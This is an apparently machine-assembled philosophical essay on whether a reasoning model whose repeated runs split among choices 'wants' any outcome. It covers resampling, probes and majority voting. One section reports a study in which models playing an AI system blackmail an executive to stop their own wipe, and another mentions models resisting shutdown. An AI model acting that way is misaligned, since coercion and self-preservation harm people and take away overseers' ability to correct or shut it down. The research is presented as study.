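# When repeated runs of a reasoning model end in different choices: which outcome, if any, is what the model wants

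## How a reasoning model reaches a choice, and what an action-based theory counts as desire

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Much of the early interest in these models came from mathematics and programming, where a question usually has a right answer, so when answers differ, some of them are wrong. People also give these models prompts with no right answer, such as which of several tasks to do next. If the same model gets such a prompt a hundred times, it may reach several different choices and give reasons for each.

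According to a popular philosophical account of desire, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model that picks different options on different runs, with nothing changed in between, seems disposed to act in several ways at once, which is awkward for this account. Some philosophers deny that a trained model can want anything. Even granting that the account can apply to a model, it is unclear which of the outcomes the model wants, or whether it wants any of them.

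### From prompt to choice

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the words "The cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To calculate these probabilities, it turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which add information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The model then uses the list at the final position to calculate the probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

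Chance enters when the program picks each token. It usually draws the token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them by a setting called temperature. If a token has probability q at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to q raised to the power 1/T. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. The program could instead always take the most probable token, and then the same prompt would always give the same text, barring small numerical differences between computers.

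A reasoning model uses this same loop to produce both its reasoning and its answer. The text it writes before giving its choice is the reasoning chain, and a run is one complete pass from the first token of the chain to the final choice. Each token in the chain becomes part of the input for everything after it, so an early draw can greatly affect what follows. The model continues from whatever opening it happens to draw, such as a remark that the user has left the choice free, or a bug report. Temperature acts directly only on tokens and affects the final choice through the whole chain, so that effect can't be calculated by applying the formula above to the shares of the choices.

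In an invented example, a prompt tells a model that three tasks are waiting and lets it pick the next one: writing a poem, fixing a bug in a Python program, or fixing a bug in a Rust program. Of 100 runs, 40 end in the poem, 35 in the Python bug and 25 in the Rust bug. A real experimenter could not conclude much from the poem's five-run lead over Python, because chance alone makes such a gap vary by eight or nine runs from one batch of 100 to the next. The example therefore assumes that the underlying probabilities are exactly 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

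Those three numbers are the model's choice distribution, the probabilities with which runs on one fixed prompt and setting end in each choice. The modal outcome is the choice that the largest share of runs ends in, even if that share is not a majority. Here it is the poem. But Python and Rust are both code, so counting by kind of task gives 60 for code and 40 for the poem, which makes code the modal outcome without any change in the model's behavior.

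The choice distribution depends on the chains in the following way:

p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(a|r,x)

Here x is the prompt, a is a choice and r is a reasoning chain. The left side, p(a|x), is the probability that a run on prompt x ends in choice a. On the right, p(r|x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the chain r in response to x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The last term, p(a|r,x), is the probability that the model ends in choice a once it has written r. The sign Σ_r means that the product of p(r|x) and p(a|r,x) is added up over every chain the model could write. There are too many possible chains to compute this sum, so researchers estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it ends in a.

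Suppose, for illustration, that half of all chains of thought are mostly about the freedom to choose, and end in the poem with probability 0.7, Python with 0.2 and Rust with 0.1. The other half are mostly about what looks useful, and end in the poem with probability 0.1, Python with 0.5 and Rust with 0.4. The overall probability of the poem is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.35 for Python and 0.25 for Rust.

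If a model writes the poem in 40% of runs, that total doesn't show whether its reasoning affects the choice. Each chain of reasoning might determine the outcome, with 40% of chains leading to the poem. Or the chains might have no effect, so that the poem has a 0.40 chance at the last step whatever the model wrote before.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The action-based theory is the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring that thing about. An organism can have this disposition without acting on it. For example, Janet may crave a mango when there are none in the house and she does not feel up to going to the shops. She still has the disposition because she would get one if it were more convenient.

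The simple version counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that mentions belief, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The woman has no general tendency to do whatever she thinks will make her stutter, so this version does not imply that she wants to. A model might have a similar tic, such as a tendency to pick whichever task the prompt lists first. On the simple version, the model would desire the first item on the list. On the belief-relative version, whether it had that desire would depend on whether it also took other means to that end.

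Even the better version has critics. The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault may be disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though he does not want to double fault. Others object that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any desire for it. Defenders have replies to both, one of which is to define a desire by its function of producing action. None of the objections is specific to machines.

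Robert Stalnaker gave the theory its best-known form in 1984. On his definition, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes, someone desires that P if she is disposed to do things that would generally make P true, supposing that all her beliefs were correct. He defines belief in a similar way: someone believes that P if she is disposed to do things that would generally get her what she desires, supposing that P and the rest of her beliefs were correct. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, says more plainly that to believe something is to behave as if it were so.

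Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini class Stalnaker's view as a narrow dispositionalist theory, one that defines belief and desire by dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states. Wide dispositionalist theories add dispositions to have conscious experiences, so under them a system without such experiences might lack full-blown desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the narrow kind to language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store observations, goals and plans as text. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, was initially described as having the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met with every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like, then included their answers in the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see this behaviour as part of a disposition to do what is likely to make the party a success, given what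 the agent has observed. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires under every viable narrow dispositionalist theory.

The party planner is an easier case than the model with three tasks, because its goal was written in English in a file and its many actions were consistent with one goal. The model with three tasks has no such file, and its choices over 100 runs are split among the three. Stalnaker's definition requires a disposition but doesn't specify how often the disposition must show itself, so it doesn't directly settle whether a choice that occurs 40% of the time counts as a desire.

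An action-based theory also doesn't settle how finely to describe what the model is disposed to do. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, discuss Millie, who wants to drink milk but is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. They argue that it is true both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk, but that no desire of hers is satisfied by just any milk. A model could likewise want to work on code without having a desire that working on just any code would satisfy. Theorists of meaning disagree about whether wanting fresh milk entails wanting milk, so one cannot simply add 35 runs for Python to 25 for Rust and conclude that the model has a desire of strength 60 for code.

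### Many beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour

Stalnaker defines desire in terms of the agent's beliefs, "whatever they are", and belief in terms of its desires, "whatever they are", so neither definition can be applied without the other. Suppose a run ends in the poem. The model may want to write a poem and believe that choosing the task is the way to do it. It may want to please the user and believe that the user would enjoy a poem. Or it may want to avoid mistakes and believe that a poem, unlike a bug fix, cannot fail a test. All three pairs of belief and desire predict the same choice, so the choice alone is not evidence for one pair over the others.

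What someone does depends on her beliefs and desires together, a point philosophers call the holism of the mental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the stock example of someone who believes it is raining. She will carry an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, remembers where the umbrella is and thinks it will help. According to the holism objection, behaviour therefore cannot determine what anyone wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes a similar point formally. It splits an agent into a reward function, which records what the agent is after, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, or rule for how to act. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, outputs exactly that policy. A policy of always writing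 poems is compatible with a planner that seeks reward and a reward function that rewards poems, but equally with a planner that avoids reward and a reward function that penalises them.

More observation does not remove the ambiguity, because the setup already assumes the observer knows the whole policy. A million runs would pin down the choice distribution to a fraction of a percentage point, but they would not rule out any of the planner-reward pairs compatible with the policy. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that the reward function and planner together contain strictly more information than the policy. It adds that an observer who knew both the planner and the policy could deduce the reward function, which is the formal analogue of inferring desires once the beliefs are known.

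In the first half of the twentieth century, the logical behaviourists hoped to translate all talk of minds into talk of behaviour. Their failure is usually explained by holism, the objection that belief and desire have to be ascribed together. A dispositionalist who doesn't attempt that translation can accept holism, as Pettit does when he has the theorist assign content to an agent's whole state of belief at once. Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality* that Stalnaker also held that a belief that P is a state which, under optimal conditions, an agent is in only if P is true, and because P is true. This ties beliefs to the world independently of desires. For a model, this approach seems most promising for simple beliefs about the prompt, such as that it mentions a Python bug, and less promising for a belief about what the user would enjoy.

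People rely in practice on assumptions about what minds are like. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an algorithm that jointly infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases from its movements in a simple grid world, and compares the results with the judgements of human subjects. Both the algorithm and the subjects tended to attribute varying choices to systematic factors, such as false beliefs and strong temptations, rather than random error. A few actions were often consistent with more than one set of preferences. However, the subjects were drawing on a lifetime of experience with other people, and it is an open question how far such assumptions apply to a language model.

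### Asking again from the same state

An experimenter can't measure a person's choice distribution by repeatedly returning her to the same state and asking the same question. If a psychologist asked her on a hundred mornings which task she would like to do, by the second morning she would remember the first. She might be tired of poems or want to seem consistent, and a theorist could always suppose that what she wanted had changed in the meantime.

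With a model, an experimenter can repeat a choice from the same starting state. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities, stay fixed after training, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that each session of a current agent starts from a blank slate. If the prompt and settings are the same and no memory feature is switched on, only the random draws differ between runs. Asking twice within one conversation is different because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. So a change in the model between runs can't explain why the runs split 40, 35 and 25, and the question of what the model wants at the start has at least four candidate answers.

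One answer is that the model wants to write the poem, because that is the most common choice across runs. Another is that the model's desire is the whole distribution, spread over all three tasks, so no single task is what it wants. A third is that each run has its own desire, in which case 40 runs contained a desire to write a poem and 60 contained a desire to fix one bug or the other. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related idea, that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Finally, what the model wants may be indeterminate, with no fact about which of these answers is correct.

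## Where sampled chains part, and whether they differ in belief or in desire

In the example with three tasks, the 100 runs can differ only in the text the model writes. When two runs end in different choices, the model may have pursued different aims, or it may have pursued the same aim with different beliefs about how to achieve it. Knowing where the runs diverge, and what the model is writing about at that point, helps distinguish these cases.

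### Cutting a chain and regenerating the rest

Researchers look for the point of divergence by resampling, which means keeping the first part of a chain and having the model write the rest many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this one sentence at a time. To measure the effect of a chain's twelfth sentence, for example, they keep the first eleven sentences and have the model write the rest 100 times, then keep the first twelve and do the same. The effect is the difference between the two distributions of final choices.

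If the model replaces a sentence with a paraphrase of it, the comparison reveals little, so Bogdan and colleagues count only the continuations in which the new sentence differs enough in meaning from the old one. They measure the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choice a when the model replaces the sentence, and Q(a) is its probability when the sentence stays. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If P is 0.60 for one of two choices, the divergence is about 0.002 when Q is 0.63 and about 0.31 when Q is 0.90.

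An older method stops the chain after a sentence and makes the model answer at once. This can miss the effect of a plan. The plan may determine which calculation the model does later, but a model forced to answer before doing that calculation will still get it wrong. On ten hard maths problems, Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

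### How much of the split the text accounts for

Suppose we group the two bugs together as code, so that the model faces a two-way choice and ends in code with probability p = 0.6. The variance of such a choice is p(1−p), which is zero when every run ends the same way and largest when the runs split evenly. Let q be the probability that a run ends in code given the chain so far. Then the variance has two parts:

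p(1−p) = E[q(1−q)] + Var(q)

E means the average over all the partial chains the model might have written by this point, and Var(q) is the variance of q across them. In the example, q is 0.9 for the half of the partial chains about what looks useful, and 0.3 for the half about the freedom to choose. The first term is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. Each value of q is 0.3 from the mean of 0.6, so the second term is 0.3², or 0.09. The two terms add up to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4.

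The text so far accounts for 0.09 of the split, and the other 0.15 depends on tokens not yet sampled. Before the first token, every run has q = 0.6, so Var(q) is zero and the whole 0.24 depends on what is sampled later. By the end of the chains, Var(q) is close to 0.24 if q is near 0 or 1 in each one, and still zero if q is 0.6 in every one.

These figures don't show whether the chains differ in belief or in desire. They also require enough data, because estimating q from S continuations adds sampling noise that raises its apparent variance by an average of E[q(1−q)]/S. With five continuations per partial chain, this noise would add 0.03 to the true variance of 0.09, making the text look more decisive than it is. With 100 continuations, it would add only 0.0015.

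### Sharp forks

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that changing a single token for another likely one can greatly change the outcome. For example, a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel will go differently from one that opens in a spaceship. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, studied how the distribution of answers changes along a chain, using two small models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With 20 continuations at each position, the distribution seemed to jump constantly. When they drew 1,000 continuations for each of two questions, most of the jumps vanished, leaving long smooth stretches and a few sharp forks. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

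A chain may also contain a single sentence after which the answer hardly changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, science and logic problems. In chains from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When they altered 20% of the numbers after this rise on a set of competition problems, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered the numbers before it.

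However, Scalena and colleagues dropped the chains for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also relied on forced answers, so the point they found is where the model becomes able to state its answer, though an earlier plan may already have made that answer likely.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to free choices, since all of these problems have right answers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors and irrelevant text into chains from nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less reliably when the change came early. A model can correct a sum by rechecking it, but if it chooses the poem over the Python bug, there is no error for a check to find. A fork might therefore have more lasting effects in a free choice.

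### Whether the choice comes before the reasoning

If a model settles its choice before writing anything, the reasons in its chain could have no effect on that choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, give some evidence that the choice is settled this early. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to predict whether each of two models would call a software tool or answer without one. Before the first reasoning token, the probe scored above 0.9 for each model on each of two sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

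Esakkiraja and colleagues also pushed the internal numbers towards or away from a tool call, which flipped between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the prompts. The chains often justified the new choice. In one case a user asked to hear a song, but the only tool available set the volume. The model had originally explained that it couldn't play the song. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

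This probe compared different prompts, though. When the prompt and settings are the same, the internal numbers before the first reasoning token are the same in every run, because sampling has not started. No probe at that point can distinguish a run that will end in the poem from one that will end in code. At best, it could detect that the model has a 0.6 probability of choosing code. The same limit applies to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which tests for the final yes-or-no answer at the last token before the reasoning. A strong early lean towards one answer can explain why most runs on a prompt agree, but the runs that disagree must diverge later.

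Probes inside the chain could look for that later point. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed one model at four points in its reasoning and found that its decision formed late. But the answer a probe reads may only be the one the model is about to mention, rather than the one it will choose. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate in a puzzle. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A matching probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention.

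A probe that outputs "Python" halfway through a run may have detected an upcoming mention of the Python bug rather than a decision to fix it. Similarly, a trace of the poem in a run that ends in code would not show that the model suppressed a wish to write one. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a signal about an option not taken may come from what the model represents about its situation, from a computation of consequences, or from what the decoder has learned to reconstruct.

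### Stated motives in the blackmail experiment

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to study a decision outside maths. A model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex learns from company emails that Kyle, an executive, plans to wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. Alex can send emails, so it can threaten to expose him.

Macar and colleagues ran the scenario on four reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the final responses into six kinds, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail, and the sentences by their role in the reasoning. Because a deleted idea often reappears later in the chain, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it did not return, and compared outcomes using only those continuations.

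Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). If blackmail were a two-way choice with a probability near 0.6, that divergence would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points in that probability. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

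Macar and colleagues selected only original chains that ended in blackmail, so their results don't show how often the models blackmail Kyle overall. The results also don't show whether a sentence about survival would matter in a chain that would otherwise have ended in a polite farewell.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to after-the-fact rationalizations than to causes of blackmail. They call this a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. The finding is good evidence that writing the motive down makes little difference in these chains, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks the motive. On an action-based theory, a model can want to survive without mentioning it, because wanting depends on how the model is disposed to act.

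Deleting a sentence also leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and several emails discuss the wipe, so a sentence about survival may add little. Macar and colleagues also quote an example plan to threaten Kyle with exposure unless he cancels the wipe. Stopping the wipe is the aim of that plan, so a desire to survive could influence the choice through sentences that count as planning.

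Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that something can affect a choice without appearing in the chain. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and selected chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer openings of these chains into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. As the copied opening grew, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps of the reasoning. An unstated motive could work the same way, although the experiment doesn't show that any model has one.

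A more direct test of the survival motive would change what blackmail can achieve. For example, the prompt could say that Kyle has no power to stop the wipe. If the model then no longer blackmailed him, this would suggest that its earlier blackmail was meant to prevent the wipe. The model might still have wanted to prevent the wipe only so that it could finish its assigned work.

### One desire with different beliefs

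Macar and colleagues also studied hiring decisions, where the chains contain many judgements about a candidate. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight prompts on which its answers varied, with a mean "yes" rate of 46.3%. They paired each résumé with several candidate names and generated 500 chains for each pairing. They then restarted every chain once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the rate of "yes" changed after each kind of sentence.

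According to Macar and colleagues, descriptions of the candidate as overqualified were among the most common sentences that strongly favoured "no", but their detailed results are more mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the "yes" rate by 2.7 percentage points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. Perhaps earlier remarks about seniority had already lowered the rate, and the model often went on to find a reason to interview the candidate anyway. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by as much as 7.5 points.

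Looking only at which sentences appear with which answers would be misleading. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

The sentences that did affect the decision are mostly about the candidate, the job or the question. The model could be trying to find a suitable employee both when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no", but reach different conclusions about whether a senior manager would suit a mid-level job. So the different answers alone are no reason to think that the model sometimes wants to interview the candidate and sometimes wants to reject him.

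The same could be true of the model with three tasks. Suppose that in one chain the model reasons that the Python bug is probably holding up the user's work, and fixes it. In another, it reasons that nothing on the list looks urgent and that the user might enjoy a poem, and writes one. A single disposition to do whatever seems most helpful would produce both choices, because which task helps the user more may depend on whether the bug is urgent.

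The model might be unsure whether the bug is urgent, and write "this looks urgent" in half its chains and "there is no rush" in the other half. If it then reasons as if the remark it sampled were certain, it will make different choices in different runs, even if it has only one aim. It would make the same choice each time if it weighed its uncertainty the same way in every run.

### Settling the disputed fact

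An experimenter can test this by stating the disputed fact in the prompt and running the model again many times. One version of the prompt could say that the Python bug is stopping a colleague from working, and another that nobody needs either bug fixed this week. Suppose the share of runs that choose code rises from 60% to 95% with the first version and falls to 10% with the second. The variance would drop from 0.24 to about 0.05 with the first and 0.09 with the second. Most of the disagreement between runs would be gone, and both shifts would be in the direction that a desire to help predicts.

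Using both versions matters because an urgent enough fact can hide a difference in desire. If the bug were about to delete the user's files, even a model that loved poems might fix it. When nothing is urgent, a model that wants to code for its own sake should still choose code.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test, in which some models stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. But telling a model which instruction takes priority is also giving it an order, which it might obey even if it wants something else. The test works better if the added text only states a fact and leaves the choice to the model.

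The experimenter also needs a control, because even a trivial change to the prompt can affect the choices. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two items it preferred, using 50 nearly identical wordings, and found that the wording could noticeably change its choices. A control prompt could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a remark about the colour of the office walls. The experimenter also needs enough runs, because with 100 per prompt, chance alone typically moves the difference between two shares near 60% by about seven points. With 1,000 runs per prompt, it moves the difference by about two.

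A fact in the prompt is there from the beginning of every run, so the model can take it into account throughout. A fact pasted into the middle of a chain may have little effect. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into their blackmail chains, the sentences generally had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects.

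The copying method from the hint experiment allows a finer version of the test. The experimenter takes openings from the original runs, half with q = 0.9 for code and half with q = 0.3, and places them after the prompt that now settles whether the bug is urgent. If the two groups end in code equally often, uncertainty about urgency probably explained the original difference between them. If a gap remains, something else in the openings is responsible for it. The openings should not contradict the new fact, because the model might spend the rest of the chain resolving the contradiction.

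### If a split remains

If some runs still disagree after the prompt settles the fact, their disagreement was not only about that fact. This would not show that they differ in desire, because they could differ in some other belief, such as whether the user likes poems or whether the model can fix the Rust bug. The experimenter could settle these questions one at a time, but behaviour alone never determines a unique pair of beliefs and desires, so the runs could always differ in some untested belief.

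The remaining split may also reflect no disagreement. If q is still around 0.5 when the chains are complete, the final draw determines the choice. A model that only wants to be helpful might also consider a poem and a bug fix equally helpful, so either choice would satisfy its one desire.

A difference in desire would be more plausible if the two groups of runs responded differently to the same information. Suppose the prompt says that the user has no use for a poem. If the runs differ in desire, those that open by discussing how to help the user should switch to code, while those that open by discussing writing for its own sake should stay with the poem. If this pattern held across many tasks and many facts of this kind, a difference in belief would be a strained explanation. It would still be unclear whether the model has both desires throughout or each chain gives its run its own desire.

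## Voting over chains, and the view that the desire is the most frequent outcome

If runs still disagree after the prompt has settled the facts, the simplest way to get a single answer is to take the most frequent one. Engineers have done this with language models since 2022, mostly in mathematics, where the most frequent answer over many runs is often better than the answer from one run. A philosopher could use the same method to work out what a model wants. On this modal view, a model wants whatever it chooses most often, so the model with three tasks wants to write the poem.

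### Counting final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of voting. Wang and colleagues first put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 chains for each question and used a simple program to read off each chain's final answer, such as the number after the words "The answer is". Finally, they returned the answer that occurred most often:

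â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

Here a_i is the final answer of the i-th chain, and 1[a_i = a] is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the chains that end in a, and argmax_a gives the answer with the highest count. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the chosen answer only needs more votes than any other answer.

The count uses only each chain's final answer, so the share of sampled chains that end in *a* estimates p(*a*|x). *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) checked this by comparing small samples with a large one. As the small samples grew, their most frequent answer came to match the large sample's.

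Self-consistency voting therefore estimates the most frequent outcome. The estimate is more reliable with more runs and a larger lead. If the poem has a probability of 0.40 and the other two outcomes have 0.35 and 0.25, the poem wins a vote over 100 runs only about 70% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 runs about 97% of the time. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the poem is ahead may stop when it is ahead only by chance. *CITE* (2026) offers a test that limits the probability of wrongly certifying an answer as the single most frequent one, whatever stopping rule the experimenter uses.

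The most frequent answer can differ from the one the most likely chain reaches. Suppose the model writes one chain, word for word, in 5% of runs, and that chain ends in the Rust bug. No other chain appears in more than 0.01% of runs. The poem is still the most frequent choice, because thousands of differently worded chains lead to it and together make up 40% of runs.

Wang and colleagues compared voting with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token and so writes only one chain. One question was how far Henry travelled between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled chains it reached the correct answer, 25, once by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and once by first working out that the second stop was at mile 45.

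On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sampled chain by its probability, which gave only 59.9%. A likely chain already turns up more often in the sample, so weighting it by its probability counts that probability twice. This favours short chains, because a chain's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and tends to shrink with length. When they corrected the weights for length, accuracy rose to 74.1%.

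### When voting helps

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation for these gains, which is that many lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of runs and gives each of fourteen wrong answers in 5% of runs. Any single run is probably wrong, but a vote over enough runs will almost always be right. According to *Slim-SC* (2025), the correct answer must be more probable than each wrong answer for voting to work, but its probability can be below one half.

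If some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, adding runs makes the vote less likely to be correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens in two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single run, a vote over 64 runs lowered Qwen's expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions and Llama's on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work on large models in which more calls improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones.

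Voting improves accuracy only slightly when strong models work on easy problems. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of maths problems with one run and 99.6% with 15 runs. The study was small, and a second model picked the most consistent answer, so it did not test a simple count of the answers.

Reasoning may also weaken the assumption that errors scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept each model's weights fixed and only switched its reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. So when the runs of a reasoning model agree, they may be making the same mistake. Agreement was also a poor sign of correctness in Bahuguna's results for Llama, a model without reasoning. On the questions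 where Llama's runs agreed most, its most frequent answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least.

### What could be the correct answer about a desire

A maths problem has a correct answer whether or not any run reaches it, and the vote is useful as evidence about that answer. For voting to reveal what a model wants in the same way, the model would need to have a desire before the runs begin. That desire would lead most chains to one choice, and scattered mistakes would lead the rest to others.

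If a model only wants to be helpful and its runs disagree about which task would help the user most, then some runs are wrong, and voting could work much as it does in mathematics. But the vote would be about how to help, and the model would want to be helpful whichever task won. If writing a poem got the most votes, that would not show that the model wanted to write poems.

Perhaps the correct answer is what the model would choose if it thought for longer. In mathematics, researchers can test whether more thought improves on the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that replace the most frequent answer after further reasoning or checking. It calls a replacement a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. If a model that thinks for longer replaces the poem with the Python bug, there is no answer key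 to show whether this is a rescue or a regression, and longer thought might simply produce a different distribution of choices.

A defender of the modal view can give up the comparison with mathematics and hold that wanting something is just choosing it most often. The vote can then go wrong only by using too few runs. This makes the view clear, but the success of voting on maths problems no longer supports it. In mathematics the most frequent answer is sometimes false, as Bahuguna's questions show, but a desire defined as the most frequent outcome can't differ from that outcome. Support for the view has to come from the theory of dispositions instead.

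### Measuring a disposition and creating one

An experimenter who runs the model 100 times and publishes the count does not change the model. A company could instead build a program that runs the model many times on each prompt and carries out the most frequent choice. The system that acts would then include both the model and the program.

Suppose the program asks the model only whether to work on code or on the poem, and each run picks code with probability p = 0.6. The runs are independent, so for an odd number of runs n, the probability that most of them pick code is

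V(n) = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five runs, code wins if it gets three, four or five votes. These have probabilities of about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. With 25 runs, code wins about 85% of the time, and with 101 runs about 98%. If p were exactly 0.5, voting would leave it at 0.5 however many runs there were.

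A single run writes the poem 40% of the time, while the system that votes over 101 runs writes it 2% of the time. The two are disposed to act differently, so if an action-based theory of desire applies to both, they may also want different things. The system's 98% rate of writing code doesn't show that the model itself is almost always inclined to write code, just as a landslide in parliamentary seats doesn't show that almost every voter supports the winning party.

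The program's designer also affects the result by choosing what the runs vote on. With 1,001 runs and three separate tasks, the poem wins about 97% of the time. If the designer groups the bugs together, code wins practically every time. The two systems are disposed to do opposite things, although they use the same model with the same choice distribution. Pooling choices can even produce an ordering of the options that appears in none of the individual sets of choices.

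Developers can also use voting to change the model. Wang and colleagues suggested using self-consistency to generate training data, so that a model would give better answers in a single run. If a developer did this with free choices and the two-way vote, single runs would pick code more often. Code might then be what the trained model wanted, but this would be poor evidence of what the model had wanted before the training.

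### The case for the modal view

The best argument for the modal view is that dispositions tolerate exceptions. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. But a crystal glass that would survive being dropped in one particular way is still fragile. Conversely, a sturdy concrete block is not fragile just because exactly the right blow to its one weak spot would shatter it.

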